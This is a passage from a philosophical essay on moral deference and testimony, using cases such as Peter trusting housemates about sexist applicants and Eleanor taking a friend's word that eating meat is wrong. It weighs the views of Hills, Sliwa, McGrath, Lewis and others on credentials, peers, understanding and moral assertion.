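To see how the circle works, suppose Peter tests two of his housemates, Ada and Beth, by asking them which of the last ten applicants were sexist. Four were, two flagrantly and two subtly. Ada picked out all four, and Beth only the flagrant two. Peter has only his own judgement to mark their answers by, and he too spots only the flagrant two, so he gives Beth ten out of ten and Ada eight. He will conclude that Beth is the better judge, though she only made the same mistakes he did. If he could mark the answers correctly, he wouldn't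 need their help. He could ask a third housemate to mark them, but then he would have to know that she was reliable.

In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath how anyone could identify a moral expert, and she contrasted the task with choosing between weather apps. If an app says it will rain in the next half hour, you can go outside and look, so you can find out which app is more reliable without understanding meteorology or consulting another app. You can also tell a good cobbler by whether the shoes are comfortable and last. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, will disagree about some moral questions, and we have no independent check on which of them is right because we have to use our own moral judgement to tell.

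McGrath considers this a deep problem but not a problem in principle. If moral theorists had a breakthrough and all came to agree, she says, it might not seem so hard to tell who the experts were. She also thinks we already get some evidence. For example, many people believe that a society that acts unjustly tends to suffer for it, so they treat unrest as a sign of injustice. This is a much weaker check than looking out of the window, since a house can be peaceful because its decisions are fair or because the people with complaints have given up making them.

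It may also be too much to ask for an independent check, because, as Sliwa has objected, we don't have one for our own moral judgement either. If lacking one disqualifies the women, it also disqualifies Peter, and then he has no basis for calling the vetoes unjust.

### What Peter can check

McGrath has proposed a way to identify better moral judges without an independent check. Suppose you and I have often disagreed about moral questions, and more often than not I have come to agree with you after further reflection, experience or discussion. It may then be reasonable for me to think that you are more likely to be right on the questions where we still disagree.

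Peter has evidence of this kind, because he can sometimes see that a subtle case is sexist when somebody explains it. Suppose Ada explains her two subtle cases to him, and he comes to see that one is sexist but can't see it in the other. He then has a case where Ada and Beth disagreed and he can tell who was right. He shouldn't count the other case against Ada, because he knows he tends to miss cases like it. One success is very little evidence, but he lived in the house for two years, which gave him time to collect more.

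This works because it is easier to recognise a right answer than to find one. Many people who can't solve a crossword clue can see that the answer fits once they hear it. The marking exercise went wrong because Peter relied on his unaided judgement, which he already knew was poor. With Ada's explanation, he can judge some of her answers more accurately than he could have answered the questions himself.

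He does have to be careful, because coming to agree with someone doesn't always mean learning something. A person who moves in with four confident people may end up agreeing with them about everything, including their mistakes. Peter should ask whether he would keep his new opinion of an applicant if Ada dropped hers. He should also remember that the cases he now understands are probably the easier ones, and Ada may be less reliable on the others.

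The women's position gives Peter another reason to trust them. Jones thinks it is enough that some people, "through social location or choice", have richer experience of certain kinds of moral problem. She doesn't go as far as standpoint theorists, whom she takes to hold that marginalised people are generally in the best position to understand the truth about social relations. Peter can find out how much experience his housemates have had by asking them, which requires no difficult moral judgement. But experience doesn't guarantee accuracy. Someone whom men have treated badly for years could become very good at recognising sexism, or could begin to suspect it where there is none.

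Peter can also check whether the women are consistent: whether they condemn a remark by one applicant but excuse it in another whom they like, and whether they agree when they haven't discussed an applicant beforehand. Chamberlain imagines the women repeatedly accusing only non-white men of sexism or sexual harassment. Peter should then remember the racist stereotype of such men as sexually predatory. Chamberlain thinks he might suspend judgement and investigate, rather than simply disbelieve the women. Checking for consistency can expose prejudice or favouritism, but not a mistaken standard that the women apply to everyone alike.

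Calling a man sexist implies something about how he is likely to behave. If Peter later works alongside a rejected applicant, he may notice that the man takes credit for his female colleagues' ideas, which would be a little like seeing the rain. Such evidence is scarce because, under the house's rules, the men whom the women veto never move in. Still, the visitor with the boxing tickets could get none, because "Watching boxing is wrong" doesn't predict anything he could look for.

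So Peter can escape the circle. He can recognise flagrant sexism and follow an explanation, and he can use those abilities to find people who judge better than he does. Someone who had neither ability would be trapped. Peter would be worse off with a question on which he and his advisers had never settled any disagreements. He might then have to rely on how well they had judged other things, and it is hard to know how far to trust someone's judgement of, say, abortion because they are good at recognising sexism.

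### The hospital ethicist

Nobody in Peter's house had a qualification in ethics, but many hospitals employ people who do. A clinician facing a moral dilemma can ask for an ethics consultation, much as she would ask for a cardiologist about a patient's irregular heartbeat. Anyone can read an ethicist's certificate, but the training behind it may not solve the credentials problem.

Singer lists five things that make someone a moral expert: skill in logical reasoning, some understanding of the nature of ethics and of moral concepts, a reasonable knowledge of the main ethical theories, knowledge of the relevant non-moral facts, and time to think. McGrath points out that undergraduates who have paid attention in an introductory course would more or less qualify. A more serious problem is that philosophy professors meet the criteria as fully as anyone could, yet they disagree with one another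 about all kinds of moral questions, so some of them must be wrong. A doctorate therefore gives us no reason to think that its holder is more reliable than a colleague who also has one and disagrees with her.

McGrath has also noticed that the final exam in her introductory course never includes questions about whether abortion is permissible or which animals people may eat. It tests whether students understand the arguments, so a student can do very well and still be wrong about what to do. The multiple-choice exam for certifying ethics consultants is somewhat different. Pierson, a medical student, looked up sample questions. Some were just about what a consultant had done in an encounter, such as assessing whether a patient could make decisions. Others were about which ethical standard was guiding the consultant's analysis, such as the patient's best interests or the choice the patient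 would have made. Pierson thought that passing certifies more than one kind of expertise, and that people don't always distinguish between them.

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think that philosophical training and experience help people acquire it. They may be right, but their view of their own profession doesn't much help a clinician judge whether that training makes them more reliable, especially since they disagree about what their expertise consists of.

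Hospital ethicists are still useful, partly because most of their work isn't about the questions that divide philosophers. According to *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, they agree that patients who are capable of deciding have the right to make bad decisions and refuse all treatment, and that someone deciding on a patient's behalf should "speak the patient's voice". Many hard cases turn on uncertainty about clinical or other facts, such as whether a patient is in pain, or whether an old advance directive still reflects what the patient wants. Suppose a daughter has to decide about treatment for her father, who signed such a directive ten years ago. An ethicist who has talked to many families in this position can tell her what to ask and what people tend to overlook. McGrath thinks this experience makes a consultant more reliable. She even says that when someone knows so much about a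 particular kind of case, it starts to seem silly to ask whether deference to them is pure.

The distinction does matter when the facts don't settle the question. Suppose the daughter learns that her father, who now has dementia, seems content, but that he firmly rejected living like this when he signed the directive. She asks whether his earlier wishes should still decide the matter. If two ethicists with the same training give opposite answers, she can't use their certificates to decide whom to believe. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that moral expertise consists at least partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If so, the daughter would have to find out which ethicist has the correct theory, which is harder than answering her original question. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* denies that an ethicist's competence depends on settling which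 theory or method is right. That view is plausible for the cases on which ethicists agree.

Looking at how the ethicists live would not settle whom she should believe. Pierson and Gibert mention research in which professional ethicists were more likely than other people to believe that one should donate to charity, but did not donate more. McGrath compares them to doctors who smoke outside the hospital. Nobody doubts that those doctors know about medicine. And even if Singer followed his principles completely, we could still wonder whether they were true.

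McGrath's main worry about institutions is that people confuse two senses of "authority". A physicist is an authority because she knows more physics, while a legislature is one because it gets to decide. Many research institutions have review boards that can stop a study involving human subjects, but that power is no evidence that a board decides correctly, and Pierson and Gibert say that different boards reach different conclusions about what counts as minimal risk. Peter's housemates had no credentials, but he had better evidence about them than a clinician may have about an ethics committee, because he had seen the women turn out to be right.

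### Are Peter and the women equals?

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces the suspicion of pure moral deference to the suspicion of deferring to a peer. It uses Thomas Kelly's definition, under which two people are peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general epistemic virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias.

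Davia and Palmira argue that to get a case of pure deference, we have to remove every ordinary reason for deferring. The speaker can't know more of the non-moral facts than the listener, or be more impartial or clear-headed, as she would be if a teacher annoyed with a disruptive student asked her to help mark his paper fairly. Once we remove these differences, they argue, the two people look very much like peers, and it is never reasonable to defer completely to a peer. Some philosophers think that peers who disagree should each keep their own view, others that they should move towards each other, and others that they should suspend judgement, but none of them thinks that one should simply adopt the other's opinion.

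A critic might object that the speaker could know more of the *moral* facts. Davia and Palmira reply that someone who uses the oddness of deference to argue against moral realism can't make this objection, because it assumes that there are moral facts of the kind she doubts. They claim only that there are no moral experts in the cases philosophers use to create the puzzle, and don't deny that there are some elsewhere.

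They also think their explanation covers more cases than the view that deference is odd because it leaves the hearer without moral understanding. Suppose you know that a neurosurgeon will erase your memory of how you made a moral decision. You will end up with no understanding whether you think the question through or defer to an equally good philosopher, yet they find that deferring still seems suspicious. They admit that intuitions about such strange cases are not very secure.

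It is unclear what their view implies about Peter. He has met the same applicants as the women and heard the same conversations, and we can suppose that he is as intelligent and thoughtful as they are. By Kelly's definition he seems to be their peer, and so he shouldn't defer to them. But he is obviously worse at recognising sexism. General virtues and equal access to the evidence don't ensure equal skill at a particular task. Two equally intelligent people can listen to the same recording, and only one of them may hear that the violin is flat.

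Davia and Palmira could say that the women's skill is a difference in cognitive equipment. Peter's deference would then be impure, and their view would rightly treat it as unsuspicious. But this makes their explanation less informative, because if any difference in moral skill makes deference impure, then pure deference is deference between peers by definition. We still need to find out how often people are peers on moral questions. Peter's case suggests that people are peers less often than they suppose.

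Their view does explain why Peter felt as he did. He was in the room and had heard what the women heard, so their verdict must have seemed like one more opinion about something he could judge for himself. This was a mistake, and other people make it on a larger scale. McGrath once argued that on controversial moral questions we have no reason to think ourselves less likely to be wrong than those who disagree with us. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* objects that people who favour gender equality are now in a position to reject this claim about that issue. If so, the fact that many people disagree with Peter's housemates about what counts as sexist doesn't show that everyone is equally likely to be right.

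### Believing people who have been wronged

The women had more skill than Peter, and they also belonged to the group that sexism harms. In *Moral deference* (1993), Laurence Thomas argued that when people from a group that society looks down on describe what they have suffered, others owe them a presumption of belief. An outsider shouldn't discount their account just because he can't imagine feeling the same way. Thomas accepted that they could still be mistaken.

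Chamberlain gives an example from a ten-week philosophy course that he and a colleague taught in an English men's prison in 2022. A prisoner he calls Nick said that nobody had offered him a boiled egg in several years there, and that this was a real injustice. Chamberlain believed him, though he still can't fully explain why it was unjust and suspects the kitchen had sensible reasons, such as safety. He thinks small deprivations can be humiliating when they come on top of many others, and that someone who has never served a long sentence is badly placed to judge how humiliating. If he had waited to understand the injustice before believing Nick, he might never have learned that anything was wrong.

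David Borman extends the point to everyone. He thinks we should accept "first-personal" moral claims, such as "that's demeaning to us", from people whose experience differs from ours, because each person is the best judge of their own interests. One of his examples is that people who neither have Down syndrome nor know anyone with it typically underestimate how good life with it can be. Chamberlain replies that nearly all of Borman's examples involve marginalised people, and that being marginalised helps explain their insight. Someone who is slighted in the same way every week knows how the slights add up. Chamberlain concludes that outsiders have a duty to defer to marginalised people about this part of their experience, though good evidence of malice or prejudice can override that duty.

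One difficulty is that the people who have suffered a wrong don't always agree about it. Chamberlain also considers a group of men who complain that women are unjustly taking their jobs, while the women deny that there is any injustice. Both groups know something at first hand. He thinks we should trust the women, because men as a group are not marginalised and the women's experience belongs to a longer history of unfair treatment. That seems right, but it means the hearer must already know which group has suffered injustice. Most people do know in this example. But when each side in a dispute claims to be the victim, the hearer can't apply the rule "believe the marginalised" until he has made a moral judgement of his own, so the credentials problem returns.

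People who feel wronged often can't say why, and Chamberlain regards this as a reason to start by trusting them. Miranda Fricker has described how, before anyone had the term "sexual harassment", women struggled to explain what was being done to them and worked it out by talking to other women who believed that something was wrong. Chamberlain supports his point with Jonathan Haidt's experiments, in which people condemned peculiar actions, couldn't explain why, and wouldn't change their minds. But Haidt designed those actions to be offensive yet harmless, so his results are at least as good a reason to think that people can feel sure something is wrong when it isn't. A complaint that someone can't explain deserves a hearing, and often belief, but the strength of the feeling behind it doesn't show that it is correct.

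Experience of a wrong also bears on some moral questions much more than on others. Nick knows what it is like to go without, but whether the prison acted unjustly depends partly on what its kitchen could safely do, and the cook may know more about that. Peter's housemates know what it is like to live with a man who talks over them, so he has good reason to believe them when they say an applicant is that sort of man. This doesn't make them authorities on whether one bad remark is enough to refuse somebody a room, or on whether a single member should be able to veto an applicant. The applicant has interests too, and so do members who have never been the target of sexism. Peter could have believed the women about every man they vetoed and still argued for deciding by majority vote.

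## Eleanor and eating meat: knowing that something is wrong without understanding why

Eleanor likes meat and has eaten it all her life, but lately it has occurred to her that this may be morally questionable. Without thinking the question through, she asks a friend, who says that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor has found this friend honest and usually right, so she takes her word for it. Hills made up this case for *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), and she thinks that Eleanor has gone wrong. Hills says that an adult who can think about moral questions has strong reasons to do so herself, and that refusing to is unacceptable.

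Hills's complaint about Eleanor applies even if her belief is true and well supported. Suppose that eating meat is wrong, that Eleanor's friend knows this, and that Eleanor has as much evidence of her friend's good judgement as Peter could have collected about Ada's. Then there is no obvious reason to deny that Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong.

A week later, someone offers Eleanor a burger grown from a few cells in a laboratory. No animal suffered or died to make it. She knows that eating meat is wrong and that the burger is meat, but she can't tell whether her friend's verdict applies to it. If her friend objects to meat because of what farm animals go through, the friend can see that this burger is different, but Eleanor would have to ask her.

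### What Eleanor can't do

Hills's explanation is that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which consists largely of abilities. To understand why eating meat is wrong, Eleanor has to judge correctly both that it is wrong and what makes it wrong. Say that it is wrong because farming causes animals a great deal of suffering for the sake of a fairly small pleasure. Then, on the account that Hills set out in 2013, Eleanor must also be able, in the right sort of circumstances, to do six things:

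1. follow someone else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude from the facts about suffering that eating meat is wrong, or probably wrong;
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar case, such as wearing fur, from similar facts;
5. give the right explanation when she starts from the information that eating meat is wrong;
6. give the right explanation in the similar case too.

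Understanding why eating meat is wrong matters when Eleanor has to judge a new case, such as a burger grown in a laboratory. The reason against eating meat does not apply to this burger, so her conclusion should change, but she never knew the reason, so she cannot work this out.

Hills also distinguishes understanding why something is wrong from merely knowing why. If the friend had added "because of what the animals suffer", Eleanor could repeat this to anyone who asked. But she might still not know whether it is wrong to eat oysters, which have no brain, or eggs from hens that a neighbour keeps as pets. Hills compares understanding to practical skills like swimming, which people learn by practising and can't easily learn from a description. She therefore thinks testimony usually fails to transmit understanding, even when it transmits knowledge.

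Other philosophers think that understanding is just more knowledge. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow to account for the importance of first-hand experience. For example, someone who has worked in a slaughterhouse might understand what is wrong with eating meat better than someone who can recite all the arguments. Sliwa compares Eleanor with Mary, who does understand why eating meat is wrong. Sliwa thinks Mary simply knows some crucial reasons that Eleanor doesn't, so Mary can give Eleanor the same understanding by telling her those reasons.

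Hills thinks it matters less than it seems whether we call understanding a kind of knowledge. Some philosophers say that knowing how to swim is ordinary knowledge of facts, but they agree that it is hard to teach someone to swim by talking. If understanding is like that, Eleanor can't get it just by taking her friend's word, even if we call it knowledge.

### From understanding to a reason not to defer

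It is useful to be able to judge new cases, but a reliable friend with a phone is useful too. Hills's main argument is about good character and about what makes an action admirable as well as right. It goes roughly like this:

1. An action is morally worthy only if the agent does the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
2. A person who acts on her own moral understanding acts for those reasons. A person who acts only because someone told her what was right does not.
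3. A good person responds to moral reasons directly, not by way of other people's judgements, so she has moral understanding and uses it.
4. So we all have strong reasons to acquire moral understanding and to use it.
5. Someone who defers on a moral question neither acquires nor uses moral understanding of it.
6. So we have strong reasons not to defer.

The second step builds on an example of Kant's. Two shopkeepers give their customers the right change, one because it is his duty and the other because cheating would be bad for business. Only the first man's action is morally worthy. Hills asks us to imagine someone who gives the right change only because another person has told him that it is right. He may mean well, unlike the self-interested shopkeeper, but he isn't responding to whatever makes it right.

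For the third step, Hills draws on Aristotle, who said that a good person sees what is true in each situation and is a measure of it, like a carpenter's rule. According to *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, Hills contrasts a person who is "her own moral compass" with one who merely has access to a compass. Eleanor has access to an excellent compass in her friend, but Hills would prefer the friend to lead her to the reasons rather than just announce the answer.

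Hills allows that some people may be right to defer. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't follow that example. Similarly, people with poor moral judgement may do best to find someone who can tell them what to do. Eleanor didn't use her own judgement, but nothing in the story suggests that it is poor.

Julia Markovits rejects the second step. She thinks the right thing for a person to do depends on that person's evidence. If a doctor tells me to take a medicine, I have a good reason to take it, and I can act for that reason. Eleanor's friend has likewise given her a good reason to stop eating meat. Hills replies that this makes it hard to distinguish the doctor, whose choice depends on what the medicine does, from the patient, whose choice depends only on what the doctor says. Similarly, the friend avoids meat because of the animals,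 and Eleanor avoids it because of what her friend told her. Markovits can say that both have acted well, but they still seem to differ, and Hills's account explains the difference.

### Hopkins's requirement

Hopkins's requirement is stricter than Hills's. Hills thinks Eleanor should aim to understand why eating meat is wrong and to judge on that basis. On Hopkins's unusability view, people shouldn't form a moral belief at all unless they grasp the moral grounds for it, so Eleanor shouldn't believe that eating meat is wrong until she does, even if testimony could give her the knowledge. Hills describes this as needing a "right" to the belief.

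It is unclear what Eleanor should do about dinner that evening under Hopkins's requirement. If she can't use what her friend said, she is back to having no opinion about meat, and presumably she can order the steak. But a person she has every reason to trust has just told her that this would be wrong. Hopkins could allow her to take the friend's word as a warning and choose the lentils to be safe. She would then be relying on her friend's word to decide what to do, and it seems rather fussy to insist that she not believe it too.

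The requirement may also rule out too much. Lewis (2020), in *The New Puzzle of Moral Deference*, points out that nobody objects when people form moral beliefs without understanding through intuition, inference to the best explanation or *reductio ad absurdum*. Suppose Eleanor works out that if eating pigs were permissible, eating dogs would be too. She is certain that eating dogs is wrong, so she concludes that eating pigs is wrong. She has deferred to nobody, but she may have no idea why eating either animal is wrong. If lack of understanding explains why deference is objectionable, her argument should be objectionable too.

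Lewis adds that deference sometimes puts a person in a better position than these other methods to act with moral worth later on. This may be because Eleanor can later ask her friend for the reasons, but she can't ask an intuition. Lewis's point is a problem for Hills as well as Hopkins, although Hills could accept part of it. She could say that people who stop at a bare intuition or a clever *reductio* also fall short of the ideal, and that we just notice it less because they got there by themselves.

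### Asking as the right thing to do

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) agrees that something is troubling about Eleanor's case, but denies that it has anything to do with moral testimony as such. Sliwa thinks part of the trouble is that the ethics of eating meat is so controversial. She compares Eleanor to someone who has bought what he took to be a Monet and finds that distinguished experts disagree about whether it is genuine. Eleanor can't settle the question by asking whichever friend is around, just as he can't settle his by picking one expert to believe, because other friends who are just as reliable in general would have told her the opposite.

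This is a good criticism of the story as Hills tells it. But we have supposed that Eleanor has evidence of her friend's reliability on this question, and she still can't say what to think about the laboratory burger. So controversy explains only some of what is wrong. Sliwa also suggests that we may be imagining Eleanor with the wrong motive. If she is a self-conscious teenager who just wants to fit in, she cares whether her friends think eating meat is wrong, not whether it is. That would be a fault in Eleanor, but she would have the same fault if she copied their opinions about music.

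Sliwa then describes a couple who do well to ask for moral advice. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding, and Sara's parents have offered less than half the cost. The couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are richer, for more. They know that Tom's parents would be happy to pay, so they aren't missing any facts about how the parents would react. But they will have to pay whatever the parents don't, and they are afraid that this will affect their judgement. So they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. Sliwa thinks it could even be a mistake for people in this position to keep deliberating once they have the answer, because they might talk themselves out of it.

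Eleanor is in a similar position. She has always enjoyed eating meat, so it would suit her to find that it is permissible. Hills wants her to think about the question herself, but her appetite is likely to distort her thinking. A friend who gave up meat years ago has less at stake, although she may want to believe that the sacrifice was worthwhile.

Sliwa argues that asking for moral advice can itself be morally worthy. In her most extreme case, Sam sees a child drowning in a lake. He thinks it would be good to save the child, but it would ruin his expensive new suit, and he can't decide. He rings a friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does. Something is plainly wrong with Sam, but Sliwa blames his ignorance rather than the phone call. Given how bad his judgement is, he should ring someone with better judgement, and he understands why he should, so the call can have moral worth.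 If he had relied on his own reasoning and happened to get the right answer, he would still deserve blame for taking the risk. Sliwa finds it odd to worry about how much credit Sam gets for the rescue, just as it would be odd to ask whether a poor swimmer gets full credit for shouting to a friend to jump in.

In this reply, Sliwa grants for the sake of argument that morally worthy action requires understanding. She has argued elsewhere that it requires only knowing that the action is right and caring about doing right. If so, Eleanor's refusal of a steak can be as worthy as her friend's, and Hills's argument fails at its first step.

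If we do grant it, Sliwa's reply works better for Sam than for Eleanor. Sam has only a few seconds, so he can't carry out a rescue that he fully understands. Eleanor has as long as she likes, so although her ignorance may be what prevents a fully worthy action, she could address it in ways other than asking for the answer. Still, Sliwa has shown that caring about doing right can be a reason to ask, so Hills can't assume that someone who defers takes morality less seriously than someone who works it out alone.

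### Passing on the reasons

Eleanor's friend could also have told her why eating meat is wrong. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons* that people can learn moral reasons from testimony and then act for those reasons. Hills accepts that they can learn the reasons but not that they can act for them in the way moral worth requires. Tobias Steinig denies that they can even learn the reasons from testimony, because he thinks a speaker who gives reasons is arguing or teaching rather than testifying.

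Jones and Schroeter answer that this depends on what the hearer's belief is based on. In an example they take from Hopkins, someone learns that solidarity with her fellow union members is a reason to go on strike now, but she can't see why it supports striking despite other considerations. If anyone challenges her, she can only refer them to the person who told her. She is relying on testimony, even though it is testimony about a reason. Jones and Schroeter agree with Hills that she doesn't yet understand, and they expect her to need help again when the situation is slightly different.

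Jones and Schroeter care about this because people who aren't equally good at judging every consideration often have to make decisions together. They imagine a dean on a committee that is hiring a philosopher. The committee has agreed to look for philosophical excellence, and its philosophers think one candidate is clearly the best. The dean comes from another field and can't see that her work is excellent, so he threatens to block the appointment, thinking he is being conscientious. If he trusted the philosophers, Jones and Schroeter say, he could support the candidate because her work is excellent, and not just because his colleagues want her.

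They admit that excellence in philosophy isn't a moral reason, but something similar could happen to Eleanor. Suppose her friend says that eating meat is wrong because of what the animals suffer, and Eleanor then turns down a steak because she can't bear to be part of that. It is hard to see what is second-rate about her motive, even if she couldn't explain why the suffering matters more than her dinner. But suppose she would have turned it down just as readily if the friend had said that cows are sacred. Then she is still relying entirely on her friend's word, and has only learned to mention the suffering. Andreas Mogensen makes a similar point about Danielle, whose friend tells her both that a war is unjust and why. If Danielle takes her friend's word for the reasons too, she seems to depend on her friend just as much as before.

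In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd argues that testimony can nevertheless be a source of understanding, provided the hearer already grasps something closely related. In one of his cases, Sarah knows that it is wrong to hit her sister to win an argument, because it would hurt her sister. She hasn't thought about her brother in this way, and she hits him to get a toy. Their mother tells her that hitting her brother is just as wrong. Sarah can fit this into what she already grasps, so she comes to understand why she shouldn't hit him. Boyd calls testimony "cooperative" when the hearer's existing beliefs contribute significantly to explaining and justifying what she learns. He contrasts it with predominantly deferential testimony, in which those beliefs contribute very little, and leaves open whether there is something wrong with relying on that kind.

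Boyd's other main case is less helpful. Sascha thinks it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures, and when he orders cuttlefish, his sister tells him he shouldn't because they are really smart. Boyd insists this is moral testimony, since she tells him what he shouldn't do. But Sascha needed only a fact about cuttlefish, so his deference is impure and a pessimist has no objection to it.

A critic might also say that Sarah's mother only gave her a premise, and that Sarah got her understanding by reasoning from it. Boyd replies that Sarah's understanding still depends on her mother's word, because she would lose it if she stopped trusting her mother's moral advice. By contrast, a logic student who finds a proof after a hint from her professor will still understand it whatever she later thinks of the professor. Boyd's reply is hard to accept, because Sarah has no need to trust her mother about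 the punch once she has seen that it hurts her brother as much as it would hurt her sister. If she would stop believing that punching him is wrong as soon as she stopped trusting her mother, she probably hasn't seen this yet.

But it makes little practical difference whether we call the mother's remark a source of understanding or a prompt for it. Suppose Eleanor already sees why it is wrong to kick a dog for fun. Her friend could say that eating meat is wrong for the same reason, because it makes an animal suffer for a little pleasure. That might be enough for Eleanor to work out what to think about fur, oysters and the laboratory burger. So even if a bare verdict can't give her understanding, she may need to be told very little more.

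### Accepting the answer and then looking for the reasons

Hills's argument has a gap between its last two steps. Even if Eleanor doesn't gain understanding by taking her friend's word, that gives her a reason not to take it only if taking it makes her less likely to gain understanding in some other way. Bread contains almost no vitamin C, but people who need vitamin C don't have to avoid bread. Lewis (2020), in *Moral Deference, Moral Assertion, and Pragmatics*, calls this problem the Incompatibility Challenge. If deference merely fails to produce understanding, it may be less than ideal, but many optimists already accept that. A pessimist has to show a reason against deferring.

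Suppose that Eleanor believes her friend and stops buying meat, but keeps thinking about it. She didn't understand why eating meat is wrong before the conversation and still doesn't just after it, so she hasn't lost any understanding. Now that she believes it is wrong, she has good reason to wonder why. She first tries the idea that it is wrong to kill any living thing, but that would rule out eating carrots. Then she tries the idea that it is wrong to kill anything that can feel pain. This seems closer, but it doesn't explain why a bad life on a farm seems to make things worse. Eventually she concludes that eating meat is wrong because of the animals' suffering. She tests this idea on fur and oysters, and finds that she can explain it to her brother.

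After a few weeks of this, Eleanor has all six of Hills's abilities. One of them is to give the right explanation of why something is wrong, given the information that it is wrong, and her friend gave her that information. Her belief no longer depends on her friend. If the friend started eating meat again, Eleanor would think the friend had made a mistake.

If Eleanor instead refused to believe anything until she had worked it out herself, she might still conclude that eating meat is wrong. But she might also decide after a week that meat is fine, because she likes it and has found an argument that lets her keep eating it. Unless she was cautious, she would eat meat in the meantime. By deferring, Eleanor avoids doing wrong during that time, and Hills can object only that her first few refusals weren't fully morally worthy.

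So Hills has given Eleanor a good reason to keep thinking after she hears her friend's answer, but not a reason to reject it. Hills's original story makes the two easy to confuse, because Eleanor accepts the answer *instead of* thinking further. If she accepted it and kept thinking, much of what seemed wrong with her would disappear. McShane's *Moral Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2018) similarly argues that depending on moral testimony is compatible with the ideal of having moral understanding and using it. Sliwa points out that nobody thinks students who want to understand physics should therefore avoid textbooks and lectures.

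A pessimist could reply that people who have the answer tend to stop looking for the reasons. Laura Callahan argues roughly this in her 2018 revision of the understanding view. She counts feeling and motivation, as well as intellectual grasp, as part of moral understanding, and she thinks that deferring reduces people's incentive to acquire it. Her claim could close the gap because it makes deference an obstacle to understanding. Slome (2021) disputes her claim in *Moral Testimony and Re-Conceived Understanding*, and Fileva, herself a moderate pessimist, thinks that the understanding view fails even in Callahan's version.

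Whether Callahan is right must depend partly on the person. When a maths book has the answers at the back, some pupils just copy them, and others use them to find out where they went wrong. One would have to study people to find out how common each response is in ethics. People may also be more curious about an answer if it requires them to give something up. Eleanor has to give up meat, so she will probably want to know why eating it is wrong.

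Another danger is that someone who already believes a conclusion will be too easily persuaded by arguments for it. If Eleanor is sure that eating meat is wrong, she may accept the first explanation that sounds good, and if her friend was mistaken, she may find reasons for something false. People who defer first do run this risk. But so do people who start from their upbringing or intuitions, and Hills doesn't tell them to give up those beliefs before they start thinking.

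The gap is not a problem for Hopkins. Under his requirement, Eleanor may not believe that eating meat is wrong until she grasps the grounds, even if believing it would help her grasp them later. But this makes the requirement look less attractive, because she would have to give up the belief during the weeks she spends working out why her friend is right.

### "Eating meat is wrong, but I don't know why"

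Lewis wants to defend moderate pessimism, so he has to meet his own challenge, which he does by looking at what people can properly say. He notices that it sounds odd to tell someone that she is morally required to donate to charity and then add that you don't understand why. It sounds just as odd for Eleanor to say that eating meat is wrong but that she doesn't know of any reason it would be. It doesn't sound odd to say that aspirin relieves headaches but that you don't know how.

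His explanation is that moral assertion has a stricter norm than ordinary assertion. To assert a moral claim without hedging, a speaker has to understand why it is true well enough to offer an explanation that a morally mature person could grasp. He gives three reasons for expecting a stricter norm. First, moral beliefs are closely connected to emotions and motives, so changing someone's moral belief affects her more than changing her other beliefs. Second, a hearer who trusts a mistaken moral claim may go on to do something wrong. Third, if the point of moral inquiry is to understand, a speaker ought to be able to help her hearer understand.

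Simion (2018), in *The Explanation Proffering Norm of Moral Assertion*, goes further and requires the speaker to actually give an explanation that suits the context. Lewis thinks this is too strict. He imagines Michael, the son of a slave owner in the American South before the Civil War, who has come to see that slavery is wrong and why. During an argument, Michael tells his father that slavery is clearly wrong, but doesn't explain why. It would be strange to say he spoke improperly.

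Lewis also thinks Eleanor would mislead people. In conversation, we expect speakers to tell us what we need to know for the purpose at hand. Most people who call something wrong have judged it for themselves and can say something in support, and everybody knows this. So if Eleanor tells her brother over dinner that eating meat is wrong, he will assume she has thought about it. If he knew she was only repeating a friend, he probably wouldn't take her word for it. By leaving this out, she gets him to believe something on a basis he would reject.

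Ordinary facts are different. Suppose Simon asks Carol whether the tables for a reception have arrived, and she says yes because Nancy told her. Simon may assume that Carol has seen them, but it normally doesn't matter to him if she hasn't.

It can also matter in Eleanor's case because of how people count opinions. Suppose Eleanor tells her brother that eating meat is wrong, he tells his flatmate, and the flatmate hears the same thing from Eleanor's friend. The flatmate may think that three people have thought the question through and agreed, when only the friend has thought it through. This could happen with any subject, but on moral questions people often have little to go on except how many thoughtful people agree, so they have good reason to want speakers to say whose judgement they are passing on.

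Eleanor could avoid misleading anyone by saying, "A friend I trust thinks that eating meat is wrong, and I believe her." Lewis agrees this would be fine but points out that it isn't a flat assertion. He thinks that if she also learned the explanation from her friend and repeated it, she would be insincere, because she would be presenting the suffering of animals as her basis for a belief she holds on her friend's word. Jones and Schroeter might disagree, since they think people can hold reasons at second hand and still act for them.

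This is supposed to meet the challenge because people are disposed to say what they believe. When Eleanor defers, she becomes inclined to assert something she isn't in a position to assert properly. Sometimes she will have a good moral reason to speak up, for example if it would stop someone from doing something cruel. She would then be right to speak, all things considered, but Lewis thinks she would still be breaking the norm. Deferring causes this tension, but it doesn't cause her lack of understanding.

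But this is a minor problem. People who know a secret are also inclined to say things they shouldn't, and they mostly hold back. Eleanor only has to mention her friend, and only until she can explain for herself why eating meat is wrong.

Lewis's preferred norm also seems to rule out speech by some people who ought to speak. A woman whose employer harassed her before anyone had the term "sexual harassment" shouldn't have had to keep quiet until she could explain what was wrong. Lewis could accommodate her, because his argument works with any norm that a person who has merely deferred can't meet. He mentions one such norm, that the speaker must have used her own judgement, which the woman meets and Eleanor doesn't. If that is the right norm, then Eleanor's flat statement that eating meat is wrong sounds wrong mainly because she is presenting her friend's judgement as her own, rather than because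 she can't explain it.

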